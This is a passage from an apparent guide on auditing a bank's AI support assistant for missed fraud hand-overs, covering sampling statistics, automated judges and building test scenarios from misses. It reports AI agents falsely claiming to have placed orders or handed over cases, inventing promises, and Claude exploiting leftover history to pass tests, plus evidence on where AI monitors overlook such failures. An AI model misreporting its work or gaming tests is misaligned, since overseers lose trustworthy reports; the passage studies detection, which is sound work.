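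The limit means that if there were more than 290 misses, reviewers would find none in a sample of 1,000 less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that 290 misses are likely. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they read. Mohl and colleagues calculated that reviewers who notice 80% of faults would need to read about 75 transcripts without finding one to rule out a fault rate above 5%. Perfect reviewers would need to read about 60. For the bank, the limit would rise from 290 to about 360 if reviewers noticed 80% of misses.

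Samples with no failures are also hard to compare. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers typically found no failures in 2,000 responses from each model. This gave them an upper limit on each model's failure rate but didn't show whether further training had made failures rarer. Similarly, a bank that finds no misses in the unmarked group before or after a change can't tell from these samples whether the change made misses rarer.

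An audit report should state how many sessions the reviewers read and how they chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined results published by AI developers, points out that "0%" without a denominator may not mean zero failures, since rounding can hide a small number of them.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

For years, lawyers have sampled the documents their searches did not select. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to give the other the relevant documents it holds. Lawyers often search a huge collection with keywords and read only the matches. In an *elusion test*, they also read a random sample of the documents that did not match. The *elusion rate* is the share of that sample that proves relevant.

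A federal court in Illinois appointed Philip Favro to settle disputes about documents in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. His July 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes one of these tests in unusual detail. Deal Genius had about 590,000 documents that its searches had not matched or that it had judged irrelevant. It read 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By then the full set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the estimate is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70 to 2,000.

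The disputed searches had just led Deal Genius to hand over 54 documents. If Favro's estimate was right, about ten times as many remained in the pile, even though the rate was only 0.08%. Favro cites a glossary in which Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, two specialists in document review, warn that a low elusion rate can mislead because it takes no account of how many relevant documents the search found.

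O2COOL then asked for one more search, which matched 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the elusion test, and he ordered Deal Genius to review the matches from a further search. But the sample had covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had about an 11% chance of including any of the 28. A random sample of that size can roughly estimate how many relevant documents a search missed, but a better search is a far more efficient way to find them. When the bank's reviewers find a miss among the unmarked sessions, they should work out why the screen overlooked it and search for similar sessions.

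The number 2,397 reflects a common practice among lawyers. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is useful when about half the documents are relevant, as in an opinion poll with two candidates, but of little use when hardly any are. Two percentage points of Deal Genius's pile is about 13,000 documents, and two points of the bank's unmarked group is 1,940 sessions, more than six times the month's total misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that a sample of 2,400 may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee that a search succeeded.

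A better method is to start from the largest acceptable elusion rate. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) reproduces a comment in which the information scientist Herbert Roitblat describes this as an "accept-on-zero" test, which he had set out in a law journal in 2007. The lawyers choose the acceptable rate, solve the zero-miss formula for *n*, the number of documents they must read, and pass the search only if none of those documents is relevant.

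The same article shows how little small samples can establish. A sample of 1,507 documents taken before the author's search contained 2 relevant ones, and a sample of 1,065 from the documents the search left behind contained 1. Roitblat pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant, so the samples could not show that the search had reduced the share of relevant documents.

A small sample of the documents a search left behind may also contain nothing relevant and so wrongly suggest that the search found everything, as Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified as relevant or irrelevant. The bank does something similar by sampling both of its groups.

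### Reading more of the sessions that matter most

For a fixed number of reviews, the bank gets the most precise estimate of the total by dividing them between the groups in proportion to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of sessions in a group and *p* is the share of those sessions that contain a miss. If *p* is 9% for marked sessions and 0.03% for unmarked ones, the best split of 1,600 reviews is about 535 marked and 1,065 unmarked. The bank will not know these shares in advance, but it can guess them for the first audit and use the previous audit's results for each later one.

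Precision is not the only consideration, because some misses do much more harm than others. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 marked sessions concern payments above £5,000. The bank might read all 200, and 400 of the other 2,800. If the reviewers find 50 misses among the large payments and 32 among the rest, the estimate is

200 × 50 / 200 + 2,800 × 32 / 400 = 50 + 224 = 274.

If the reviewers had not separated the groups, they would have estimated 410 misses from the 82 they found in 600 sessions. The formula corrects for reading a larger share of the large-payment sessions by giving each session a weight of *N*/*n*, the number of sessions in its group divided by the number read. A miss involving a large payment counts once, and a miss in one of the other marked sessions counts seven times. Complaints can form another group in the same way. If the reviewers read all of them, each has a weight of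 1, and complaints no longer distort the total.

The weights can differ widely. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) studied software that removes signs of a person's race from documents used in criminal charging. The researchers planned to check 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones. Each sampled short document therefore represented about 26 short documents, and each sampled long one represented about 140 long ones. They used these sampling probabilities to keep the short documents from dominating the results.

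At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues set each item's chance of selection in proportion to the number of times people saw it multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. They add a small constant to the score so that even items with very low scores can be drawn. The score affects only which items get checked, not the verdict on them, and they weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Across three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

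Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score made the range of uncertainty about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Low-scoring items were then so unlikely to be selected, and weighted so heavily when they were, that one violation among them could change the estimate greatly.

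When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the range of uncertainty grew by between 27% and 63%. The bank's screen should behave similarly. If it stops recognising some fraud reports, more misses will move to the unmarked group and the estimated total will become less certain, but it will not be biased as long as reviewers keep sampling both groups at random.

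For the weights to be right, the bank must decide the groups before anyone reads the sessions and record which group each session came from. *RealCompanion* stores the group each message was sampled from and never recalculates it, even when later checks show that the message belonged elsewhere. If a reviewer finds an obvious fraud report in the unmarked sample, the session keeps its weight of 97, because moving it to the marked group would erase the evidence that the screen missed it.

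When an automated judge reads sessions alongside people, its reliability can also help decide where to use human reviewers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends more human reviews where the judge is worse at predicting human ratings, and finds the largest savings when the judge's accuracy varies widely between groups.

### Customers who return and sessions that run for hours

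A customer who gets no help with a strange payment may come back three times and get no help each time. The audit correctly counts three misses, but they affected only one person. The bank should therefore also estimate how many customers experienced at least one miss. A random sample of sessions is poorly suited to this because a customer with ten sessions is ten times as likely to appear as a customer with one. The bank can instead draw customers at random and read some or all of their sessions. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage method for estimating how many Pinterest users saw at least one item that broke the rules.

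Reading several sessions from each customer also gives reviewers background, such as whether the fraud team already had an open case. But one customer's sessions tend to resemble one another, so each additional session adds less new information. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which *Does sampling using random digit dialling really cost more* defines as the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give.

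When every customer contributes the same number of sessions, *k*, the design effect is about 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the results of two sessions from the same customer. If the bank reads three sessions from each of 200 customers and *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 600 sessions are as informative as 300 from a simple random sample.

It is not a problem if a few customers appear twice in a simple random sample of sessions when the aim is to count one month's misses. Repeated customers matter more when the bank uses that month to predict later ones. If one business customer accounts for a third of the misses, the total could fall sharply when that customer leaves.

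Long agent sessions raise a similar difficulty because one session can contain many opportunities. A coding agent might have to load the bank's security procedure every time it changes the login system, perhaps 20 times in a six-hour run. In the formula, *m* should be the number of misses, which may be larger than the number of sessions. But the zero-miss limit applies to sessions with at least one miss, and up to 290 such sessions could together contain thousands of misses.

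To get the miss rate, reviewers should divide the estimated total of misses by the estimated total of opportunities. Averaging the rates of individual sessions gives too much influence to sessions with few opportunities. If one session has a single opportunity and the agent misses it, and another has 20 opportunities and the agent misses 2, the average of the two rates is 55%, even though the agent missed only 3 of 21 opportunities, or 14%.

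If reviewers do not have time to judge all 20 opportunities in a session, they can choose five at random and count each one four times. They will still need to read enough of the earlier trace to know what the agent had been told. The bank can also give long sessions a higher chance of selection, since they contain more opportunities, and correct for this by giving each of them less weight in the results.

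The opportunities within a session are rarely independent. An agent that does not find the security procedure the first time may miss it 19 more times for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* makes the related point that repeated attempts at one task in developers' tests do not count as separate trials. Suppose reviewers find no misses in ten sessions with 100 opportunities each. If they treat these as 1,000 independent observations, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.3%. If the agent always behaves the same way throughout a session, they have only ten observations, and the limit is 26%.

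The right figure usually lies between the two. When the sample contains some misses, reviewers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sessions from it at random, with replacement, and recalculating the miss rate each time. The spread of the results reflects how much sessions differ. This doesn't work when there are no misses, because every recalculated rate will be zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to put the number of sessions into the zero-miss formula.

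## How far can an automated judge be trusted to find misses?

An *automated judge* is a model that reads a session and decides whether it contains a miss. The bank could have one read all 100,000 sessions in a month, far more than its reviewers can. In staged tests, judges find most skipped steps if they can see the tool record and are given an exact question. Their raw counts are much less reliable because, when misses are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false alarm rate is low.

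### Setting up the judge

A judge that sees only the customer's request and the final reply cannot detect a skipped step that leaves the reply unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk by planting single faults in correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

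In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested what information helps judges catch errors. He or she took correct runs by agents in a simulated medical-records system, made 416 copies with one planted error each, and gave them to six judges. Each judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged. Showing judges the records system's responses as well as the agent's requests raised this score by 39 percentage points. Adding the agent's written reasoning brought no overall improvement. The bank's judge should therefore see the messages, tool calls and results, and can probably do without the assistant's reasoning.

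The judge also needs a separate question for each expected action. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each aspect of quality. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports on a judge with broader questions, which scored a food-ordering agent only on understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalisation. In 114 sessions, the judge's notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, but it had no suitable category for these problems and marked 113 of the sessions down for brand voice.

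A verdict is easier to check when the judge must quote evidence for it. The prompt in *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns across many traces, requires trace identifiers and direct quotations for every finding. A missed hand-over leaves no text to quote, but the judge can quote the message that made the hand-over necessary. The bank can therefore give the judge the same narrow questions its reviewers answer, about what the customer said and whether an exception applied, and require a quotation with each "yes".

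An ordinary program can then confirm that the quotations appear in the trace and check whether a case reached the fraud team's queue in time. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks and all 60 orders that the agent reported but never placed, while the judges caught an average of 95% of the skipped checks and 80% of the unplaced orders. That checker could read laboratory values from fixed fields, but customers report fraud in their own words, so the bank still needs a model to answer the questions about the conversation.

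The judge should be able to answer "unknown". Anthropic recommends this so that a judge does not invent an answer when it lacks information. The bank can send sessions marked "unknown" to its reviewers, who may also conclude that they cannot tell.

Finally, the bank has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of its reviewers. It should measure *sensitivity*, the share of real misses that the judge flags, and *specificity*, the share of sessions without a miss that it leaves unflagged. Simple agreement is a poor measure because a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.7% of the bank's sessions. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a rule-based measure of whether answers rested on evidence agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

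### Why omissions are harder to judge

If an assistant makes a wrongful refund, the judge can find the refund in the trace. But nothing in the trace marks where a missing hand-over should have been, so the judge must first infer that one was due.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well judges detect missing facts, compared with added or altered ones, in medical notes written by AI. They checked notes against transcripts of the consultations, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. Eight versions of a judge rated each note separately, using the transcript. Counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 50%, the judges rated the flawed note worse than the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

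Rewording the instructions helped only a little. One judge had been told that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not improve detection. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues had more success by turning the search for omissions into a series of checks. One method first listed the important facts in the transcript, without looking at the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. It flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt describing a similar procedure flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones. Both methods still missed most of the incomplete notes. Results also depend on the list of facts, since a cruder method that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged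 98.7% of complete notes.

These judges looked for missing facts in notes rather than missing actions, and the eight basic versions ran without extended reasoning. Even so, the results support giving the judge a short list of expected actions, which the bank's reviewers have already written. Fox and colleagues found omissions hardest to detect when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, so the bank's judge might pass a session in which the assistant mentions the fraud team but never hands over the case.

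### How well judges find missing actions

Ghafouri and Mohammadi both reported some omissions by agents separately from other errors. The judges in this table saw the full trace.

| Study | Missing action | Runs with the omission | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri | Required laboratory check, planted | 38 | 95% |
| Ghafouri | Medical order the agent reported as placed, planted | 60 | 80% |
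| Mohammadi | Eligibility check before a refund, planted | 50 | 100% |
| Mohammadi | Agent stopped before finishing, planted | 50 | 88% |
| Mohammadi | Agent stopped before finishing, not planted | 13 | 46% |

The 95% overstates how well the judges told faulty runs from correct ones. For missing steps, the share of runs flagged in Ghafouri was at most 74 points higher for faulty runs than for correct ones, so the judges must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of the runs with skipped laboratory checks.

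The last row is the closest to the bank's problem. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 sessions and used a rule-based checker to find its mistakes. In all 13 sessions where the checker found a mistake, the agent had stopped early, mostly in cases it should have escalated to a person. The judge flagged only six of these, along with four of the 47 sessions that the checker had passed. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution. None of the planted faults followed this pattern. Thirteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that planted omissions may be easier to find than natural ones.

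None of these tests used real customers. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent in commercial use, but they used software to generate the customers' messages and did not report omissions separately.

### Rare misses and false alarms

Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%, and misses occur in 0.3% of sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
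| With a miss | 300 | 255 |
| Without a miss | 99,700 | 997 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,252** |

The judge flags about 1.25% of sessions, but only 255 of its 1,252 flags (about one in five) are right. If the bank reported the flags as misses, it would overstate the number of misses fourfold. The judge is still very useful for finding misses, because reviewers would find one miss in every five flagged sessions they read, compared with one in every 333 sessions drawn at random.

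Ghafouri calculated that, for the best of the six judges, 25% of warnings would be right if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% would be right if 5% did.

The bank can raise the share of correct flags by running the judge only on the 3,000 sessions that its screen marked as likely fraud reports. About 270 of those contain a miss, so with the same error rates the judge would flag 257 sessions, and 230 of those flags (89%) would be correct. The share would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because the marked sessions without a miss look much more like misses than ordinary sessions do. If specificity fell to 95% in this group, 63% of the flags would be correct.

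### Correcting the judge's count

If the bank knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. The judge's flags are a mixture of real misses and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

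This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way. For the bank, it gives

(0.0125 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0025 / 0.84 ≈ 0.3%,

which is correct. But suppose the bank wrongly believes that specificity is 98.5%. The formula then gives

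(0.0125 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.985 − 1) = −0.0025 / 0.835 ≈ −0.3%.

An error of half a percentage point in specificity changes the bank's estimate from 300 misses to minus 300. The estimate is negative because a judge with 98.5% specificity would be expected to flag about 1.5% of sessions even if there were no misses, and this judge flagged fewer than that.

Measuring specificity accurately enough requires reviewing many sessions. If reviewers confirm that 1,000 sessions contain no miss and the judge flags 10 of them, specificity could plausibly be from 98.2% to 99.5%. The corrected number of misses would range from below zero to about 900. To narrow the uncertainty to 100 misses either way, reviewers would have to confirm that about 54,000 sessions contain no miss, which is more than half the month's total.

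The correction works much better where misses are common. Among the 3,000 marked sessions, the same half-point error would change the estimate only from 270 to 254. The bank would have to measure the judge's error rates on marked sessions, since they may differ from its error rates on other sessions.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews made similar points. The judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. It also varied the two error rates at random when calculating the range of uncertainty. This matters because 94 dissimilar pairs are too few to measure specificity precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also gives a method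 for including this uncertainty. If the bank's corrected rate is below zero, the bank should report the upper end of the range as well, because a zero alone would suggest that there were no misses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two more limits. The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Reusing the same error rates for another model also assumes the judge is equally accurate on that model's output. If a new version of the bank's assistant wrote more convincing replies when it failed to hand over a case, the judge might overlook more of its misses.

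### Checking only what the judge flags

The obvious way to test a judge is to have people read the sessions it flags. Suppose the bank's reviewers read all 1,252 and confirm 255 misses. They then know that about one flag in five is right. They also know specificity quite precisely, because the 997 false alarms are about 1% of the sessions without a miss, whether the month contained 300 misses or 3,000.

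But they have learned nothing about sensitivity, because the 255 confirmed misses could be 85% of 300 actual misses or 10% of 2,550. This problem is called *verification bias*. If the bank's only record of misses comes from sessions the judge flagged, the judge will appear to have found every one.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people read every session. In one batch of 100 sessions, the agent's automatic pass-or-fail check failed none, but human reviewers found 23 defects. Reviewers who read only failed sessions would have missed all of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not have helped either, since it cannot produce a positive estimate from a flagged rate of zero.

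That result is weak evidence of how well the judge itself can spot problems. In a larger set of 220 sessions, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail check used only technical failures and a few fixed rules, not the judge's notes or scores. An operator should therefore test the whole path from the judge's verdict to the miss log.

To measure sensitivity, the bank needs misses that people found without the judge's help. Its random sample of 600 marked sessions contained 54 such misses. If the judge flags 46 of them, its sensitivity is about 85%, with a plausible range of 73% to 93%.

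The bank can then estimate the month's total misses without the Rogan–Gladen correction. Reviewers removed the false alarms when they read the flagged sessions, so they can divide the 255 confirmed misses by the judge's sensitivity. This gives 300, with a range of about 275 to 350. When reviewers can read all the flagged sessions, or a random sample of them, this method is far more precise than correcting the raw count.

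All 54 known misses came from sessions the screen had marked, so they don't show how well the judge works on unmarked sessions. It may do worse when customers describe fraud in unusual words, which the screen is also likely to overlook. The bank can add planted sessions with unusual wording, but Mohammadi's results suggest that these may make the judge look better than it is, so the bank still needs the random sample of unmarked sessions.

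### Judges that share the model's blind spots

The bank's assistant may have failed to hand over a case because it treated an explanation of card disputes as enough. A judge built on the same model might also accept that explanation as enough, and the audit would then miss the cases the assistant gets wrong. DistressBench, a test of crisis conversations, gives some support for this concern, since models often produced justifications for leaving out a crisis resource.

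The evidence that judges are worse at assessing models related to them is weak. In Mohammadi's 60 sessions, the same model ran the support desk and judged it, and it overlooked seven of the 13 early stops. No unrelated model judged those sessions, so it is unclear whether one would have done better. Ghafouri found that the share of errors that judges caught was 10 percentage points lower in runs by agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the type of error.

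Unrelated judges also make many of the same mistakes. Combining the verdicts of Ghafouri's six judges, which came from three model families, raised the gap between faulty and correct runs to only about 85 points, from 81 for the best single judge. Asking one judge several times may help even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three answers from the same model, and the vote missed 42 of 50 promises the agent had invented. In 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three answers flagged the session.

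*AgentLTL* chose a judge from outside the group of models it tested. But Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade conversations with other models in the GPT-5 series, and they acknowledge that their validated grading procedures may still be imperfect. A judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but the bank should test whether it adds anything. It can give both judges the 54 misses that reviewers found independently and check whether the other developer's judge detects any that the first judge overlooked.

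### When the judge changes

If an update lowers the specificity of the bank's judge from 99% to 98.5%, the number of flagged sessions rises from 1,252 to about 1,750, a 40% increase, even though the assistant's behavior has not changed.

Newer judges are not consistently stricter or more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models that scored research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model was stricter on examples the researchers had prepared, but not clearly so on a wider set of proposals. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote different comments on each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that marked essays. Agreement with human markers improved in two cases, worsened in two, and showed no clear change in the fifth.

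Even the software that runs the model can change a judge's verdicts. Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only the request and reply on a newer version of the serving software, with the same model and prompt, and it flagged 23 of 100 correct runs instead of 33. The judge that checked every step was much more stable, giving the same verdict on 392 of 400 runs.

The bank should therefore keep the judge's model, instructions and software unchanged for as long as it can. When it can't, a fixed set of sessions with human verdicts can show whether the judge has changed. Li (2026) calls these sessions *anchors* in *Who Drifted*. The assistant's behaviour in them never changes, so any change in the judge's verdicts on them must come from the judge. When Li simulated the monitoring of quality scores, regularly rescoring the anchors detected a real version change in all 60 runs.

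Li's method also accounts for repeated checking. A common alternative runs an ordinary statistical test on recent results every time a new one arrives. Each test may have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but with so many tests, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. That should reveal a collapse like Mistral's, but not the half-point change in the bank's example. Among 200 sessions without a miss, a judge with 99% specificity would raise about two false alarms, and one with 98.5% would raise about three. To detect a change that small, the bank can run both versions of the judge on the same month of sessions and have people read a random sample of those where the verdicts differ. If the new version flags 500 more sessions and nearly all of them are false alarms, the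 increase comes from the judge, not the assistant.

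## How do recurring misses become evaluation scenarios?

After reviewers confirm a miss, the bank still has to find out whether it belongs to a pattern and build a test for it. An engineer who rewrites the assistant's instructions needs to know before release whether the assistant would now hand over the cases it missed. A count of misses doesn't show this, so reviewers also have to record how each miss happened.

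### The miss log

A log entry should let someone who has never seen the session understand the miss and find it. The bank's entry for the customer who had never been to Lisbon might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session and point | Session 48213, 14 September, the customer's fourth message |
| How reviewers found it | Random sample of the sessions marked by the screen, with a weight of 5 |
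| Rule | Disputed payments, version 3 |
| Condition | The customer wrote that they had never been to Lisbon, where someone had spent £212 on their card |
| Expected action | A case in the fraud team's queue by the assistant's second reply |
| What the assistant did | Explained how card disputes work |
| What it had to work with | The payment details and the hand-over tool |
| Reviewer's note | "Answers as if this were a general question about disputes" |
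| Harm | Two more payments, £640 in total, before the customer phoned |
| Versions | Assistant 4.2, instructions of 1 September |
| Suspected cause | The assistant never attempted the hand-over, since its raw output contains no tool call |
| Group and scenario | To be added later |

Reviewers should fill in the harm last, after they have given their verdict.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding and explaining agents' failures that uses a shorter record with four fields: the wrong or omitted action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. The trigger matters most when engineers build a test, because the test has to reproduce that condition. The bank needs the extra fields to estimate how common each kind of miss is and which version of the assistant produced it.

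Late hand-overs need more detail. hamel.dev recommends continuing the trace after a person takes over and recording how long the customer waited, what information the person received and how the case ended. If the payment details are missing from the hand-over, the fraud team may have to start again.

### Notes first, then categories, then counts

The same guide recommends that reviewers begin with free-form notes on whatever went wrong, sort similar notes into categories, and only then count them. Reviewers who start with a fixed list of categories tend to overlook problems outside it. They can still write the expected-action rule in advance, because they use it to decide whether a miss occurred and use the categories to describe what the assistant did instead.

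A model can help with the sorting, but the guide suggests that a person annotate at least 30 traces first, because a model's early guesses can bias the person's judgement. It also suggests that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, since later failures often result from it. Auditors of missed actions should be careful with that advice, because if the assistant misreads a date and then fails to hand over the case, a log of first failures would omit the missed handover.

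Suppose the bank's reviewers sort the 54 misses from their sample of marked sessions into groups. Each miss represents five sessions, so the reviewers can estimate the monthly number in each group.

| What the assistant did instead | Misses in the sample | Estimated misses in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Explained how disputes work | 24 | 120 |
| Suggested that the customer had forgotten the payment | 14 | 70 |
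| Claimed to have handed over the case, but no case reached the queue | 9 | 45 |
| Handed over the case too late | 5 | 25 |
| Other | 2 | 10 |

These groups describe symptoms, so failures in the same group can have different causes. Of the nine false claims, six may have occurred because the assistant never called the hand-over tool, and three because the parser rejected the call it wrote. New instructions might fix the first six but wouldn't help with the rest. The bank should therefore store the suspected cause in its own field, and groups should be split by cause before anyone designs a fix.

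hamel.dev advises reviewers to postpone the search for causes until they have decided which problems matter most, partly because they can then read more sessions. Huang and colleagues instead have a model propose a cause for every failure and group the failures by cause from the start. In their example, an agent that finishes a calculation but never saves the report belongs with one that queries a database and never exports the result. An agent whose attempt to save the file failed belongs elsewhere, although the user is missing a file in all three cases.

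Their method produces very specific groups. It generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or one for every two or three failures. The failures came from 22 combinations of model and agent software, all in staged tasks. One description covers agents that transfer a customer to a person and then skip the remaining steps, and another covers agents that keep planning a tool call without making it. Groups this small help an engineer who already knows which problem to fix, but a bank deciding what to fix first will want broader ones.

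Two of their checks would be useful for any log. One deals with groups in which each entry resembles the next, but the first and last have little in common. Huang and colleagues split such groups until the members resemble one another more than they resemble anything outside the group. This raised agreement between the descriptions and a model's judgements from 78.0% to 91.8%.

The other check requires a description to fit every failure in its group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. They accepted the rest of the wrong ones, so neighbouring groups may still overlap.

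### When a pattern deserves a scenario

The bank could treat a pattern as recurring when it affects at least three customers in one audit or appears in two audits in a row. Counting customers rather than sessions prevents one person who returns five times from creating a pattern. The bank should also account for the sampling weights, because each miss from the unmarked sample represents 97 sessions. One such miss might represent more misses than a whole group from the marked sample, though an estimate from one session is very uncertain.

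A pattern in the log does not prove that the assistant will repeat the mistake. Huang and colleagues test whether an agent repeats an error by writing *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, the data or the output format. When they have at least three siblings, they classify the error as the agent's own behaviour if it recurs in two-thirds or more of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. They call anything in between weak evidence. With fewer than three siblings, they leave the question open.

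This rule shows that an error can recur, not that it is frequent, because the agent gets several attempts at each sibling and one error makes that sibling count. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an agent that makes the mistake on 30% of attempts would meet the two-thirds standard about 73% of the time. The bank should therefore record the share of attempts that fail as well as the classification.

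A single miss can still deserve a scenario if the harm is great enough. Suppose one customer asked how to move £40,000 to a "safe account" and the assistant explained the steps without warning that it could be a scam. It would make no sense to wait for two more customers to lose their savings when adding a test takes little work. For serious errors, hamel.dev recommends running even an expensive test before each release, provided someone has shown that the error can happen, which a real miss does.

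Some common misses don't need a scenario straight away. If the assistant's instructions never mentioned the fraud team, engineers should add the missing sentence and see which misses remain. The guide recommends automated judges only for failures that persist after such obvious fixes because, by its estimate, each judge will need at least 100 labelled examples and regular maintenance. The bank's hand-over scenarios are easier to score because an ordinary program can check the queue.

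Anthropic's testing guide, from January 2026, suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects that a small set can detect. A small set becomes less useful as the agent improves. With 30 scenarios, a rise in the pass rate from 70% to 80% means three more passes, which could easily be luck.

### From a real session to a scenario

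An engineer first cuts the session at the opportunity. The Lisbon scenario keeps everything through the customer's fourth message and removes the assistant's reply and everything after it. If the opportunity built up over several messages, the engineer should cut after the message that made the hand-over clearly due. hamel.dev calls this "N-1 testing" because the model receives all but the last turn of a real conversation and writes the next one. According to the guide, this often works better than a fully simulated conversation, though it is less flexible.

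The bank's rule allows the assistant two replies, so the test may need another message from the customer. If the assistant first asks whether the customer still has the card, a fixed answer such as "yes, and I didn't make this payment" will usually fit. The engineer can also test the customer's fourth message alone. If the assistant still fails, the earlier conversation did not cause the miss, and a shorter scenario is enough.

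Next, the engineer removes or rewrites personal details. Lisbon could become Porto and £212 could become £198, but the payment should still be made abroad and the customer's spelling should stay the same. hamel.dev warns that such edits can change the behaviour under test. Someone with permission to see the original can check for this by running both versions. If the assistant fails in six out of ten runs on the original and in none on the edited version, the edits probably removed something that contributed to the failure.

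The engineer then restores what the assistant had at that moment, including its instructions, its list of tools and the results of earlier tool calls. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software that records each call to a model or tool, then replays some calls from the record and reruns the others. They tested it on six invented incidents, such as a refund whose amount came from the order number. When they replayed every call from the record, the test gave the same verdict on the faulty and repaired code, because neither version ran. When they reran the tool, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six incidents.

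Those incidents were wrongful actions, and a scripted stand-in replaced the model, so the results do not show how well replay reproduces a model's omissions. Omissions are also difficult to replay because the record of a missed hand-over contains no response from the hand-over tool, which the assistant never called. Chronicle stops with an error if a replayed step happens more often than it did in the recording, so an improved assistant that correctly called the tool could stop the test. The bank has to let the hand-over tool run too, connected to a test copy of the fraud team's queue.

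Each run should also start from a clean state. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts. In the bank's test, a case left over from the previous run could let the next run pass without a hand-over. It could also trigger the exception for customers who already have an open case, so the assistant would be right to do nothing.

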